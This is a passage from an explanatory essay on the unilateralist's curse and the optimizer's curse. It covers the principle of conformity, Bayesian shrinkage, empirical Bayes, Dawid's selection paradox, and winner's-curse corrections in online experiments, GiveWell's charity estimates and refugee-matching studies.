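One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not. Austin reportedly said that a few could do little harm and might provide a touch of home. They multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. A more recent essay, *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, imagines ten organizations that all want to protect AI systems that might have minds. Nine correctly conclude that they should not make the subject a political issue yet, but the tenth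 does so anyway. If each organization judges such questions correctly 90% of the time, and they err independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will get it wrong.

The model also applies in reverse, when any member of a group can block something. If a resolution is worth +1 and each of five countries can veto it, at least one will veto it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, but acknowledge that many of their vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest misjudgments about the common good.

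### How a group can protect itself

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy. It says that an agent in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, to the point where the group no longer acts too often. They describe several ways to do this. With five agents and noise of 1, the model gives the following results.

| How the group decides | An act worth −1 goes ahead | An act worth +1 goes ahead |
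|---|---|---|
| Each agent follows its own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One agent, chosen arbitrarily, decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The agents average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

Pooling the estimates works best, but it is often impractical. The agents may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing the information is the act in dispute, as when scientists wonder whether to publish something that could help make a weapon. And people often still disagree after hearing the same evidence.

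If the agents can't talk, each can still raise its threshold for acting. An agent's decision makes a difference only if all the others decline to act, so it should judge the act's value assuming they have. Suppose the true values of possible acts form a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in each estimate also has a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two agents should act only on estimates above 0.54, and each of four only on estimates above 1. Raising the threshold from zero to 1 cuts the chance that four agents carry out an act worth −1 from 50% to about 9%, and they would still carry out an act worth +1 in 94% of cases. Rational bidders at an auction make a similar adjustment. But each agent has to know roughly how many others there are and how noisy everyone's estimates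 are, and people are not very good at this kind of calculation.

The third approach changes what people do but not what they believe, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A group might agree to follow existing laws, to hold a vote, or, if no vote is possible, to act only when a majority would probably approve. In 1974, for example, a large group of American microbiologists paused their research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

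It is less clear who should vote. If only those able to carry out the act can vote, this excludes everyone who decided long ago that the act was a bad idea and never acquired the means to do it. It also excludes the people the act would affect, who may number in the millions.

### Objections to the unilateralist's curse

The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that only irrational agents would behave as the model describes. It considers scientists who must each decide whether to write a risky paper that is equally likely to be good or bad for the world. Suppose there are fifteen of them, each has an impression that is right 75% of the time, and publishing a bad paper is as bad as losing a good one. If they just follow their impressions, a harmful paper gets published 99% of the time. But a scientist who thinks the paper is a good idea should realize that her choice matters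 only if the other fourteen stay silent. If they are silent because they all think the paper is a bad idea, she is almost certainly mistaken and should stay silent too.

But the others can reason the same way. If everyone would stay silent whatever they thought, she learns nothing about the paper from their silence and should go back to trusting her own impression. In the essay's stable solution, scientists with a bad impression stay silent, and those with a good one write only some of the time, about 15% with these numbers.

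This is a real improvement, but the fifteen rational scientists would still publish a harmful paper 43% of the time and fail to publish a good one 18% of the time. Adding more scientists would barely change either figure. If they decided by majority vote, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time, and the essay recommends collaboration. It is uncertain how many real people reason like these rational scientists. The essay cites an experiment in which individual jurors adjusted their votes to the voting rule, and a study of federal auctions in which firms bid quite rationally. But the students who bid for jars of coins hardly adjusted to the number of rivals.

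*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects on historical grounds that some people have done great good by acting alone. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged fellow doctors to wash their hands. The essay argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the wish to fit in already hold most people back, and that a principle of conformity would only hold them back further.

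Bostrom and colleagues had conceded part of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them. One reply is to include outsiders in the imagined vote. Another is that people may remember successes more easily than failures. They also point out that if people were far too deferential in the past, the curse could have done good on balance by pushing them the other way, but that it might still do harm today in a field like science, which now rewards independence.

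Several of the heroes on the list don't fit the model. A commenter on the essay notes that the curse assumes agents who share an idea of the common good and disagree only about how to serve it, and doubts that this was true of Galileo and the Church, or of Ellsberg and his colleagues. It was certainly not true of Tubman and the slaveholders, who were not estimating the same quantity. Semmelweis fits better, since the doctors who rejected his advice presumably also wanted their patients to live, but a hospital that tries handwashing and finds it useless can stop.

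Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. Suppose a researcher's computer screening finds a molecule that might treat malaria but also flags possible side effects. Many others are screening molecules too, so the researcher who is keenest to proceed may well be overoptimistic. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because drug development has many later stages designed to find side effects. Similarly, an entrepreneur whose idea everyone else thinks worthless will probably fail, but society benefits from having people who try. In both cases, other people can catch the mistake or limit the harm.

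Armstrong thinks individual caution matters most where no such safeguards exist. He gives three kinds of case: small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Research that makes flu viruses more dangerous is an example of the first, because the usual scientific reviews were not designed for a small chance of catastrophe. Leaded gasoline is an example of the second. Governments in the 1920s had little ability to detect or control pollution, so nothing protected the public from its designer's mistake. Armstrong places future artificial intelligence in all three groups. He also thinks a large technology company needs to be more careful than a small one, because it can get a popular but harmful product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to withdraw it.

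## Bayesian shrinkage as a correction

Pooling estimates or raising the threshold for action can stop a group from acting on one member's error. Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy that a single agent can use: correcting each estimate before choosing. The agent uses Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior, then picks the option with the highest posterior mean. This is how the restaurant score of 8.2 became 7.6. Statisticians call the adjustment *shrinkage* because it moves every estimate toward the prior mean.

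### The shrinkage formula

Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean *p* and standard deviation τ, and the estimate *e* has bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ. A possible true value *t* is less plausible the further it lies from the estimate, and also the further it lies from the prior mean. Bayes' rule multiplies the two bell curves, so the most plausible *t* is the one that minimizes

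(*e* − *t*)² / σ² + (*t* − *p*)² / τ²

At the minimum, (*e* − *t*) / σ² equals (*t* − *p*) / τ². Solving for *t* gives

corrected value = α × *e* + (1 − α) × *p*, where α = 1 / (1 + (σ/τ)²)

The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, whose peak is its mean, so this is the posterior mean. On average, a fraction α of the estimate's distance from the prior mean is real. α is 1 if there is no noise, ½ if the noise equals the spread of true values, and close to 0 if the noise is much larger.

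In titotal's simulation, the true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. The grounded charities' estimates had noise of 50, so their α is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The speculative charities' estimates had noise of 200, so their α is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. With a prior mean of zero, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a grounded charity and 50 for a speculative one. The correction therefore typically puts the top grounded charity ahead of the top speculative one, even though its uncorrected estimate was only half as high.

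After this correction, a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high as a grounded charity's to rank equally with it. When titotal ranked the charities by corrected value, a grounded one came first about 90% of the time. The corrected ranking picked the right kind of charity 75% of the time, compared with about 30% for a donor who took the estimates at face value. Following it also saved more lives than always choosing the top grounded charity, because a speculative charity's estimate was occasionally high enough to justify funding it.

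The value of α depends only on the ratio of the noise in the estimates to the spread of the true effects. If one kind of charity has twice the noise of another but its true effects also vary twice as much, both get the same α. An agent that marks down every uncertain option without considering how much options of that kind really differ is not applying this formula.

### Why it works

A blog post, *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), gives a short proof that shrinkage removes the overrating.

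1. Consider all the cases in which the agent would see exactly the same set of estimates. By definition, an option's posterior mean is its average true value across those cases.
2. The agent's choice depends only on the estimates, so it picks the same option in all of those cases. On average that option is worth its posterior mean, and the overrating averages zero.
3. This is true for every possible set of estimates, so it is true overall.

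The same reasoning shows that no other rule using the same information has a higher expected value. For any given set of estimates, the option another rule picks is worth its posterior mean on average, which can't exceed the highest posterior mean on the list.

The proof holds without bell curves, equal noise or independent errors, but it requires the right prior and the right model of the noise. A puzzle noted in the post shows how much the prior matters. With a very wide prior, α is almost 1 and the corrected values are practically the same as the estimates, yet only choosing by the estimates is supposed to produce overrating. The explanation is that the proof averages over true values that are as spread out as the prior, so the best option usually wins by a wide margin and noise hardly matters. An agent that adopts a wide prior because it knows little gets almost no protection if the true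 values in fact lie close together.

### When to act and when to ask

The formula also shows why acting was a better bet than asking only when the agent with ten plans had an estimate above +4. With a prior mean of −1, a spread of 1 and noise of 2, α is 0.2 and a plan's corrected value is 0.2 × *e* − 0.8, which is above zero only if *e* is above 4. The best-looking plan usually has an estimate well below that, so the agent should usually ask first.

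In general, an agent should depart from a default whose value it knows only if

estimate > default + (σ/τ)² × (default − prior mean)

The second term is the extra margin that a plan needs. It is zero if the average plan is as good as the default, however noisy the estimates are. If the average plan is worse, the margin grows with the square of the noise. For this agent, it would be 0.25 with noise of 0.5, 1 with noise of 1, and 16 with noise of 4. Halving the noise therefore cuts the margin to a quarter, so an agent that wants to act more often has a good reason to improve its estimates first.

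With the bar at 4, the agent still carries out a plan about 12% of the time. It gains only about 0.02 on average over all cases, but the naive version loses 0.3.

### Estimating the spread from the estimates

An agent usually doesn't know how much the true values vary, but a batch of estimates gives some evidence. The variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the noise, so an agent that knows the noise variance can subtract it to estimate the variance of the true values. For the executive's thirty projects, the standard deviation was $111,800 for the estimates and $50,000 for the noise, and √(111,800² − 50,000²) recovers the true values' standard deviation of $100,000. Using the data to estimate the prior is called *empirical Bayes*.

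A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* made up an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on each box shows the number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls. The first box is labeled 50, and its dice have only one side, so it holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine have twenty-sided dice and are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. A naive optimizer takes the box labeled 60.

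Empirical Bayes gives a different answer. The nine labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die has a variance of 66.5, which leaves only 5.0 for real differences between the boxes. So α is 5.0 / 71.5, or 0.07, and the box marked 60 has a corrected value of 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4, or 49.4, which is slightly worse than the sure 50. The commenter had actually put 45 coins in each of the nine boxes.

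The agent makes the right choice here, but only narrowly. The corrected value is still 4.4 coins too high, because the dice happened to raise the batch's labels on average. Nine labels are also too few to estimate a variance well. Their variance could easily have been 100 instead of 71.5, in which case α would have been about a third and the corrected value of the box marked 60 would have been 52.4.

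*SAGE* (2026), which describes a system for improving AI prompts through repeated online tests, applies the method to real data. The average variant improved the result by 1.02%. The true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88%, and the typical standard error was 3.05%. These figures imply an α of about 0.28, so a variant with a measured gain of 8% would have an estimated true gain of about 2.9%. The system promoted each cycle's winner and built on it, and compounding the winners' measured gains gave a total of 29.4%. *SAGE* considers this total too optimistic because it also compounds the overestimate in each winner's gain.

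A *hierarchical* model also puts a prior on the prior's mean and spread. The agent starts with a rough idea of what such options are worth and revises it using the batch. The corrected values then move toward a blend of the initial guess and the batch's average. Smith and Winkler used such a model, as did Gelman and his colleagues a year later.

### Is the curse just a misuse of estimates?

Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked whether the whole subject comes down to one mistake, treating unbiased estimates as posterior means. Smith and Winkler gave a similar diagnosis when they wrote that "the key issue here is proper conditioning". They meant that the agent should ask what true value to expect given the estimates, as the daughter had to do with her 8.2.

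So the commenter is right in principle, and an agent whose estimates are already correct posterior means should not expect to be disappointed, on average, by picking the option with the highest one. But the mistake is easy to make. Review averages, experimental results and cash flow forecasts are unbiased estimates at best, and people choose by them every day without applying a prior.

Another objection in the same discussion is that corrected estimates are still estimates, so they have the same problem. The proof above shows that they don't if the prior is right, because the error remaining in a posterior mean is unrelated to its rank. If the prior is wrong, some of the problem remains.

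Some estimates already include a correction. GiveWell multiplies the income gains measured in studies of deworming programs by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal thinks it would be a mistake to add a correction for the optimizer's curse, since the factor already allows for the chance that the experiment overstated the gains. Shrinking an estimate twice can make an agent pass over a good option.

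### Dawid's paradox

Oddly, the agent's bar of 4 doesn't depend on the number of plans. A plan that looks worth +5 has the same corrected value whether it was the only plan or the best of ten thousand. Most people would intuitively expect a bigger discount in the second case, and standard statistical practice would apply one.

The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a posterior is the same whether the agent chose an option in advance or picked it for its high result, because the posterior already takes all the data into account. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated this with simulated drug trials. As with the ten plans, the noise was twice the spread of true effects. Senn kept the best-looking drug of ten in 500 runs and a randomly picked drug in another 500. The best-looking drugs were better on average, but among drugs with the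 same measured effect, the average true effect was about the same in both groups. For each extra unit of measured effect, the true effect rose by 0.20 for the selected drugs and 0.19 for the random ones, compared with 0.2 from the formula.

This is because an agent with a definite prior already knows what drugs of this sort are like. In a later post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) compares such a prior to having seen thousands of treatments, each measured on an enormous sample. Nine more rough measurements add almost nothing to that. The best of ten thousand plans still gets the larger discount that people intuitively expect, because it has a higher estimate, and higher estimates shrink by more.

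Senn also gives a case in which the agent must adjust for selection. Suppose a laboratory tests one drug 200 times, splits the results at random into ten groups of 20, and reports only the highest group average. All ten averages measure the same true effect, so the reported one is on average too high by 1.54 times the noise, whatever the prior. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, make the same distinction for online experiments. A company needs no further adjustment if it tests many different changes and launches the winners, but it does need one if it tests a single change several times and counts only the successful tests.

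Options that resemble one another fall between these extremes. In Senn's example, a laboratory tests several related compounds. One has a measured effect of 3 and the others average 1. If the compounds' true effects are independent, the first has a corrected value of 2, however many others there are. If compounds in the same family are equally active and activity varies only between families, the others' lower results are evidence that the 3 was luck, and the corrected value falls to 1.6 with one other compound and to about 1.14 with nine.

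*Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) reports that several studies trace the paradox to priors that treat the options as independent. That is a fair diagnosis for anyone who sees only the winner's result. But an agent that uses all the results needs no further correction for selection, even when the options are related. In Senn's formula, the estimate for a compound depends on its own result and the average of the others, not on whether it ranked first.

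The executive therefore also needs the estimates for the twenty-nine projects her analysts rejected. Because she isn't certain of her prior, she can use them to check whether the whole batch looks suspiciously good and how widely the estimates scatter. If she were certain of it, the recommended project's estimate would be enough.

Dawid worried, as Senn's post relays, that selection can greatly increase a conclusion's sensitivity to the prior. An example from García Rasines's lecture notes, in *Selective Inference*, shows how. A researcher measures an effect with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 and reports it only if the measurement is positive. If the measurement is 2 and the prior is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bayes' rule shrinks the estimate to 1. If the prior's standard deviation is 10, the same rule gives 1.98, which is almost no correction.

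### Correcting without a prior

In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) developed a correction that needs no prior. The winner's estimate must have been higher than the runner-up's, so they find the true value for which the observed estimate would be the median of all estimates above the runner-up's. The corrected estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the true values are. The correction hardly changes the estimate of a winner far ahead of its rivals, but it may greatly reduce the estimate of one that won narrowly.

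Their main example is JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. Twelve sites showed little effect on earnings. At the thirteenth, in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The government then tried to copy the San Jose program at 12 new sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than the control group in the third and fourth years.

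Andrews and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's curse alone can't explain the failure at the new sites. In simulations with similar numbers, the winning site's estimate was too high about 85% of the time, but San Jose was so far ahead that correcting for selection hardly changed its estimate. The San Jose center had also done well in a separate trial, so it probably had something that the new sites lacked, such as its ties to local employers.

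Correcting without a prior makes estimates less precise. Andrews and colleagues also studied the choice of neighborhoods where poor children earn more as adults. Without correction, the top neighborhoods in 50 areas appeared to raise a child's adult income rank by an average of 12.25 percentile points, with intervals 1.13 points wide. The correction reduced the estimated gain to 8.19 points but widened the intervals to 21.46. A hybrid method, which limits the size of the correction, gave a gain of 10.27 points with intervals 3.58 points wide. The empirical Bayes intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area, largely because the true effects didn't follow a bell curve.

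A simpler method is to choose with half the data and estimate with the other half. This removes the overrating but makes the choice worse. In the JOBSTART simulations, the average effect of the chosen site was over 25% smaller than with all the data. The correction of Andrews and colleagues doesn't change the choice, so it avoids that loss but can't help an agent whose choice is wrong. Shrinkage can help such an agent when the noise is unequal, because it then changes the ranking.

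### How well it does in online experiments

Companies that run thousands of online experiments can check corrections against later results. Mudd and colleagues at Meta took 167 experiments that the company had repeated, testing the same change on new users, and compared three forecasts of the repeat result.

| Forecast | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| First result at face value | 0.128 |
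| Ordinary shrinkage | 0.112 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 0.101 |

Ordinary shrinkage cut the error by 12% and the hybrid method by 21%. The repeats were noisy too, so even a perfect forecast would have shown some error, and the true improvement is probably larger than these percentages.

Meta's own hybrid method estimates the spread of true effects from past experiments, then widens the prior for any experiment with an extreme result. If the noise and the spread are both 1, ordinary shrinkage halves every estimate, while the hybrid method cuts an estimate of 1 to 0.33 but an estimate of 5 only to 4.3. This works if a few changes really have very large effects. It would be dangerous where the errors have the long tails, as in the simulation of lucky firms, because it shrinks the most extreme estimates by the smallest proportion. A randomized experiment with many users rarely produces such errors,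 but an analyst's forecast of an innovative investment might.

Data from Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, suggest why a constant discount does poorly. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) modeled 82% of the platform's variants as having no effect and the rest as having effects with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The base conversion rate (the share of visitors who take the desired action) was 63.3%. With 570 visitors per variant, these figures imply that when the apparent gain is 3 points, the expected true gain is only about 0.4 points, because the result is probably noise. When the apparent gain is 6 points, the expected true gain is about 4.3, because noise seldom produces a gain that large.

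Berman and colleagues then simulated experiments with this model, using 2 to 10 variants and 5,700 visitors in total, and compared shrinkage with several other methods. No method was best on every measure. With few variants, shrinkage toward the average had the lowest squared error, but *cross-fitting*, which uses each half of the data to pick a winner and the other half to estimate its value, had the least bias. With more variants, methods that resample the data had the lowest squared error.

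Taking the highest uncorrected result chose the variant at least as well as any other method. The variants had equal numbers of visitors, so their results were nearly equally noisy. Methods that choose with half the data do worse. Suppose two variants differ by half a standard deviation of individual outcomes, and each has 50 visitors. By Berman and colleagues' formula, someone who uses all the data picks the worse variant 0.6% of the time, compared with 3.9% for someone who uses half.

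The correction can still change the decision if the company already has a version that works. Suppose switching to a new variant is worthwhile only for a gain of at least 2 points. Given the Optimizely figures, a company that takes results at face value would switch for an apparent gain of 3 points, while one that shrinks them would switch only if the apparent gain were closer to 6.

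## Wrong priors, wrong models and wrong measures

Meta could test its corrections because it had repeated 167 experiments. Most agents have no comparable check, and a correction based on a mistaken input can leave them nearly as overoptimistic as before.

Suppose an agent is choosing among fifteen speculative charities like those in titotal's simulation. Their true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives and the noise has a standard deviation of 200, but the agent believes the noise is only 50. As before, the top estimate averages about 388 lives, and the charity chosen saves about 78 on average. The agent multiplies the estimate by an α of 0.8, which would be right if the noise were 50, when the correct α is 0.2. It therefore expects to save about 311 lives and overrates its choice by 233, compared with 310 without any correction. It would make the same mistake if it knew that the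 noise was 200 but believed that the true effects had a standard deviation of 400, because α depends only on the ratio of the two standard deviations.

Looking at the data can make this worse. The fifteen estimates have a standard deviation of about 224, twice what the agent expects, so it will probably notice that something is wrong. But if it uses empirical Bayes, it will attribute any scatter beyond the assumed noise to real differences. It would then estimate the standard deviation of the true effects as √(224² − 50²), or about 218, raise α to 0.95, and expect to save 369 lives. To avoid this, it needs information about either the noise or the true effects from another source.

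Errors in the corrections are also subject to selection, because the agent tends to choose the option whose noise it has underestimated. Suppose two options each have an estimate of 100 and a prior mean of zero, and the right α for both is 0.5, so each is worth 50 on average. The agent guesses each α independently and is equally likely to guess 0.3 or 0.7, so its guesses are right on average. But it picks the option with the higher corrected value, which is 70 three times out of four and 30 otherwise, for an average of 60.

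### Where the prior comes from

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a 2019 essay by Christian Smith, argues that agents seldom have the prior that the correction requires. Smith had worked at GiveWell for two and a half years, mostly in charge of its main cost-effectiveness analyses. Smith accepts that the Bayesian correction may be excellent for an organization with long records of its forecasts and the measured results. But few charitable programs have rigorous measurements of their impact, and many causes are too new to have any record.

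The essay borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman for replacing a hard problem with an apparently simple solution that turns out to be more troublesome. Such solutions tend to rely on a simple method that would supposedly settle everything if we had something we usually lack. Here the method is Bayes' rule, and we lack the prior.

People without data sometimes treat all possibilities as equally likely. This can work. If a friend calls from a coffee shop one block away and you forget to ask in which direction, you can pick one at random and find her within three blocks. But suppose a vitamin has large benefits at one dose and a charity plans to give three times as much. You could assume a 50% chance that the benefit rises faster than the dose and a 50% chance that it rises more slowly, but you would do much better to ask a vitamin expert. Christian Smith writes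 that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". Smith also tries to guess the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a brain on a computer) within the author's lifetime, first guessing 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and then compromising on 1 in 1,000. A ranking of causes that uses such numbers could change completely from one guess to the next.

The essay criticizes Luke Muehlhauser, who called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and Karnofsky, who had conceded much of its point eight years earlier. Karnofsky's GiveWell post *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) says that donors must adjust rough estimates with a prior but can rarely do so sensibly by explicit calculation.

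Karnofsky's example is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews. At the time, it treated each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Under this rule, a beer with 20 reviews averaging 4.8 scores 4.42 and ranks above a beer with 1,000 reviews averaging 4.3, which scores 4.29. If the site added a hundred average reviews instead of ten, the scores would be 3.85 and 4.24, and the order would reverse. BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings had changed dramatically when it lowered the number. BeerAdvocate can calculate the average score of all its beers, but for a deworming charity it isn't clear whether the prior should be the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and nobody has those averages.

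Karnofsky's answer was to rely on intuition, which draws on far more experience than anyone can write down, and to present it openly as intuition so that other people can challenge it. Christian Smith finds this odd, because anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation, even if they can't justify the prior well. If they can't describe one, they are using ordinary good judgment, and calling it a Bayesian adjustment makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

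A case known as Pascal's mugging shows how much can depend on the prior's shape. A stranger demands $10 and threatens enormous harm if refused. Karnofsky assumes a prior in which the values of a person's possible actions form a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that paying the stranger is worth *X*, but the estimate is so rough that its noise also has a standard deviation of *X*. Its corrected value is then *X* / (*X*² + 1). That is 0.5 if *X* is 1, about 0.1 if *X* is 10 and about 0.001 if *X* is 1,000, so the corrected value shrinks as the threat grows.

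This reassuring result comes from the bell curve, which makes an action worth 1,000 standard deviations practically impossible. Suppose the person also allows a one-in-a-million chance that the threat is exactly as serious as the stranger says. The rough estimate barely changes that chance, so if *X* is a billion, paying is worth about 1,650, far more than anything else the person could do. The person can't tell from life experience whether the right chance is one in a million or one in a trillion, yet the decision depends on it.

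Some critics of Christian Smith's essay replied that an agent has a prior even if it doesn't state one. An agent that takes its estimates at face value acts as if true values could vary without limit, which is also a prior, and usually a bad one. The critics also pointed out that the essay's advice to prefer options that look good under several different models is still subject to the curse, because an option can look good under several models by luck.

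The critics are right that a poor prior is often better than none. For the fifteen speculative charities, any α from 0 up to 1 gives a better forecast for the top charity than the raw estimate does. But a better forecast doesn't always lead to a better choice. If the speculative charities' true effects had a standard deviation of 400, an agent that still used an α of 0.2 would choose a grounded charity about half the time, although the best-looking speculative one would save about four times as many lives. A rough prior is safe for tempering expectations, but riskier for choosing between different kinds of option. As titotal notes, good data on true effects mostly exist where the estimates were already fairly accurate, so agents have little to guide them in correcting the estimates that most need it.

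### How GiveWell corrects its estimates

GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, responds to critics who said GiveWell's rankings were exposed to the optimizer's curse. GiveWell's researchers discount the inputs to their models rather than the final figures, because they find it easier to judge whether a single number, such as the effect of deworming on income, is plausible than whether a program's overall cost-effectiveness is. They apply little or no discount to the trial results for seasonal malaria medicine, since the trials were good and their results were consistent. They discount the results for vitamin A supplements because the trials were weaker and the biology is less clear.

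*GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* explains the largest discount, the multiplier of 0.13 for deworming. The trial in Kenya found that deworming children raised their later income by about 10%. GiveWell's prior was about 1%, and an informal Bayesian update raised its best guess to about 1.4%.

These figures imply that GiveWell moved its estimate only about 4% of the way from its prior to the trial's result. If the trial had found an effect of 20% instead of 10%, the same weights would have raised the best guess from 1.4% to only 1.8%. If the prior had been 2% instead of 1%, the best guess would have been about 2.4%. The case for deworming therefore depends more on what GiveWell believed beforehand than on the trial.

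Other evaluators have made different choices with the same evidence. SoGive's *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022) first cuts the measured effect from 10.9% to about 3.7%, because some of the dewormed children may have taken good jobs that would have gone to other people. It also rejects one of GiveWell's methods, a series of intuitive guesses, partly because that method makes it easy to count the same doubt twice. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* argues that the income gains seem to fade over time, while GiveWell's model assumes that they last. When the institute asked about this, GiveWell cited its strong prior beliefs and the discount it had already applied. GiveWell also removed deworming from its top charities, and Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reports that GiveWell was more uncertain about deworming than about the programs it kept.

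GiveWell found cases in which it had not been skeptical enough. To estimate how well mosquito nets work in each country, it averaged local tests of whether insecticide still kills mosquitoes. These tests are so noisy that results within one country often range from 0% to 100%. GiveWell had cut the estimated effect of nets by 59% in Chad but by only 14% in neighboring Nigeria, and may have sent too little money to Chad as a result. It plans to move each country's figure toward a regional average or to use another team's Bayesian estimates.

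One critic, Noah Haber, proposed ranking programs by a pessimistic estimate, such as the 20th percentile of their possible cost-effectiveness. GiveWell declined because its inputs already include discounts, so this would correct for the same uncertainty twice. titotal isn't fully convinced by this defense, which seems to treat each program in isolation and ignore that GiveWell picked the ones that looked best. Dawid's argument implies that GiveWell needs no further adjustment for selection if its discounts are right. But GiveWell acknowledges that it doesn't know whether they are, because it never observes the true effect of deworming on income.

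### Refugees, accurate models and split samples

GiveWell has one main trial of deworming. Even an agent with tens of thousands of past cases can badly overrate its choices if its model has the wrong form.

In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed a way to help refugees in the United States find work. A statistical model uses past cases to predict each refugee's chance of getting a job in each location. An algorithm then assigns people to locations to maximize the predicted number who find work, within each location's capacity. The team estimated the benefit by adding up the same model's predictions for the new assignments.

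Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, call this model-based evaluation. They searched ten years of *Management Science* for studies that estimated a model from data, used it to improve a decision and reported the gain. Of the 55 they found, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 used the same model to choose the decision and to evaluate it. Many gave no justification, but 25 cited the model's accuracy and 19 its stability across samples.

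The researchers then simulated a refugee program in which matching couldn't help. Each refugee's chance of finding a job was the average of two numbers, one for the person and one for the location. A good location raised everyone's chances by the same amount, so as long as every location was full, moving people around could change who found work but not the expected number who did. In each run, they trained a model on 33,000 simulated refugees and used it to assign another 1,000. With boosted trees, the kind of model Bansak's team had used, the estimated increase in employment from matching was around 60%, although the true increase was zero. Published studies of real refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

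Two other kinds of model also showed false gains, though smaller ones. Those models did worse than boosted trees in other versions of the simulation, so Bastani and colleagues warn against concluding that they are safer.

A model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the option it favors. One of their proofs uses an example that could describe a drug whose benefit rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, and then drops to zero at the maximum. Suppose an analyst has unlimited data on randomly chosen doses and fits a straight line from zero. The line's typical error is about 6, because it is far off only for the last 1% of doses. But the line keeps rising, so the analyst recommends the maximum dose and predicts a benefit of 99.5, when the true benefit is zero.

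Splitting the sample doesn't help. An analyst who chose the dose with half of the data and evaluated it with the other half would fit the same line to both. Splitting removes errors that differ between the halves, such as those due to lucky patients, but leaves any error that both halves share.

Models more flexible than a straight line can also make errors that repeat from sample to sample. They need *regularization*, a built-in pull toward simple patterns that keeps them from fitting noise, and this pull can itself cause such errors. Bastani and colleagues imagine two cities, A and B. A refugee's prospects depend only on a trait such as language skill, which matters equally in both, but nearly all past refugees went to B. The data can't show whether the skill matters everywhere or only in B, so the regularized model splits the effect equally between these two explanations. Its predictions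 for B are right, but it underestimates how much poor language skills hurt people in A. The algorithm therefore sends the refugees with the weakest skills to A and reports a gain that doesn't exist. A second sample would contain equally few refugees from A, so a model trained on it would make the same error and appear to confirm the gain.

The simulation also tested a related safeguard, which evaluates the assignments with models trained on random resamples of the data. The false gain stayed as large as before with one kind of model, shrank but remained large with boosted trees, and mostly disappeared only with the third kind.

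This kind of evaluation would probably report a large gain whether or not refugee matching works, but none of this proves that matching doesn't work. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to Bansak's team before publishing it, and the team responded with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the gain without relying on the model's predictions. The team took the refugees who had happened to go to the location the algorithm would have picked and compared their actual employment with the overall rate, giving more weight to those who had been unlikely to go there.

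In the 2018 data, 33.7% of refugees found work, and the original method predicts a gain of 13.2 percentage points. The model-free estimate is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 28.8. In newer data, the model predicts a gain of 8.4 points and the model-free estimate is 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7. The team also tried methods that use observed outcomes to correct the model's predictions, and several variations of each. The estimated gain was positive in every version, and most of the intervals excluded zero.

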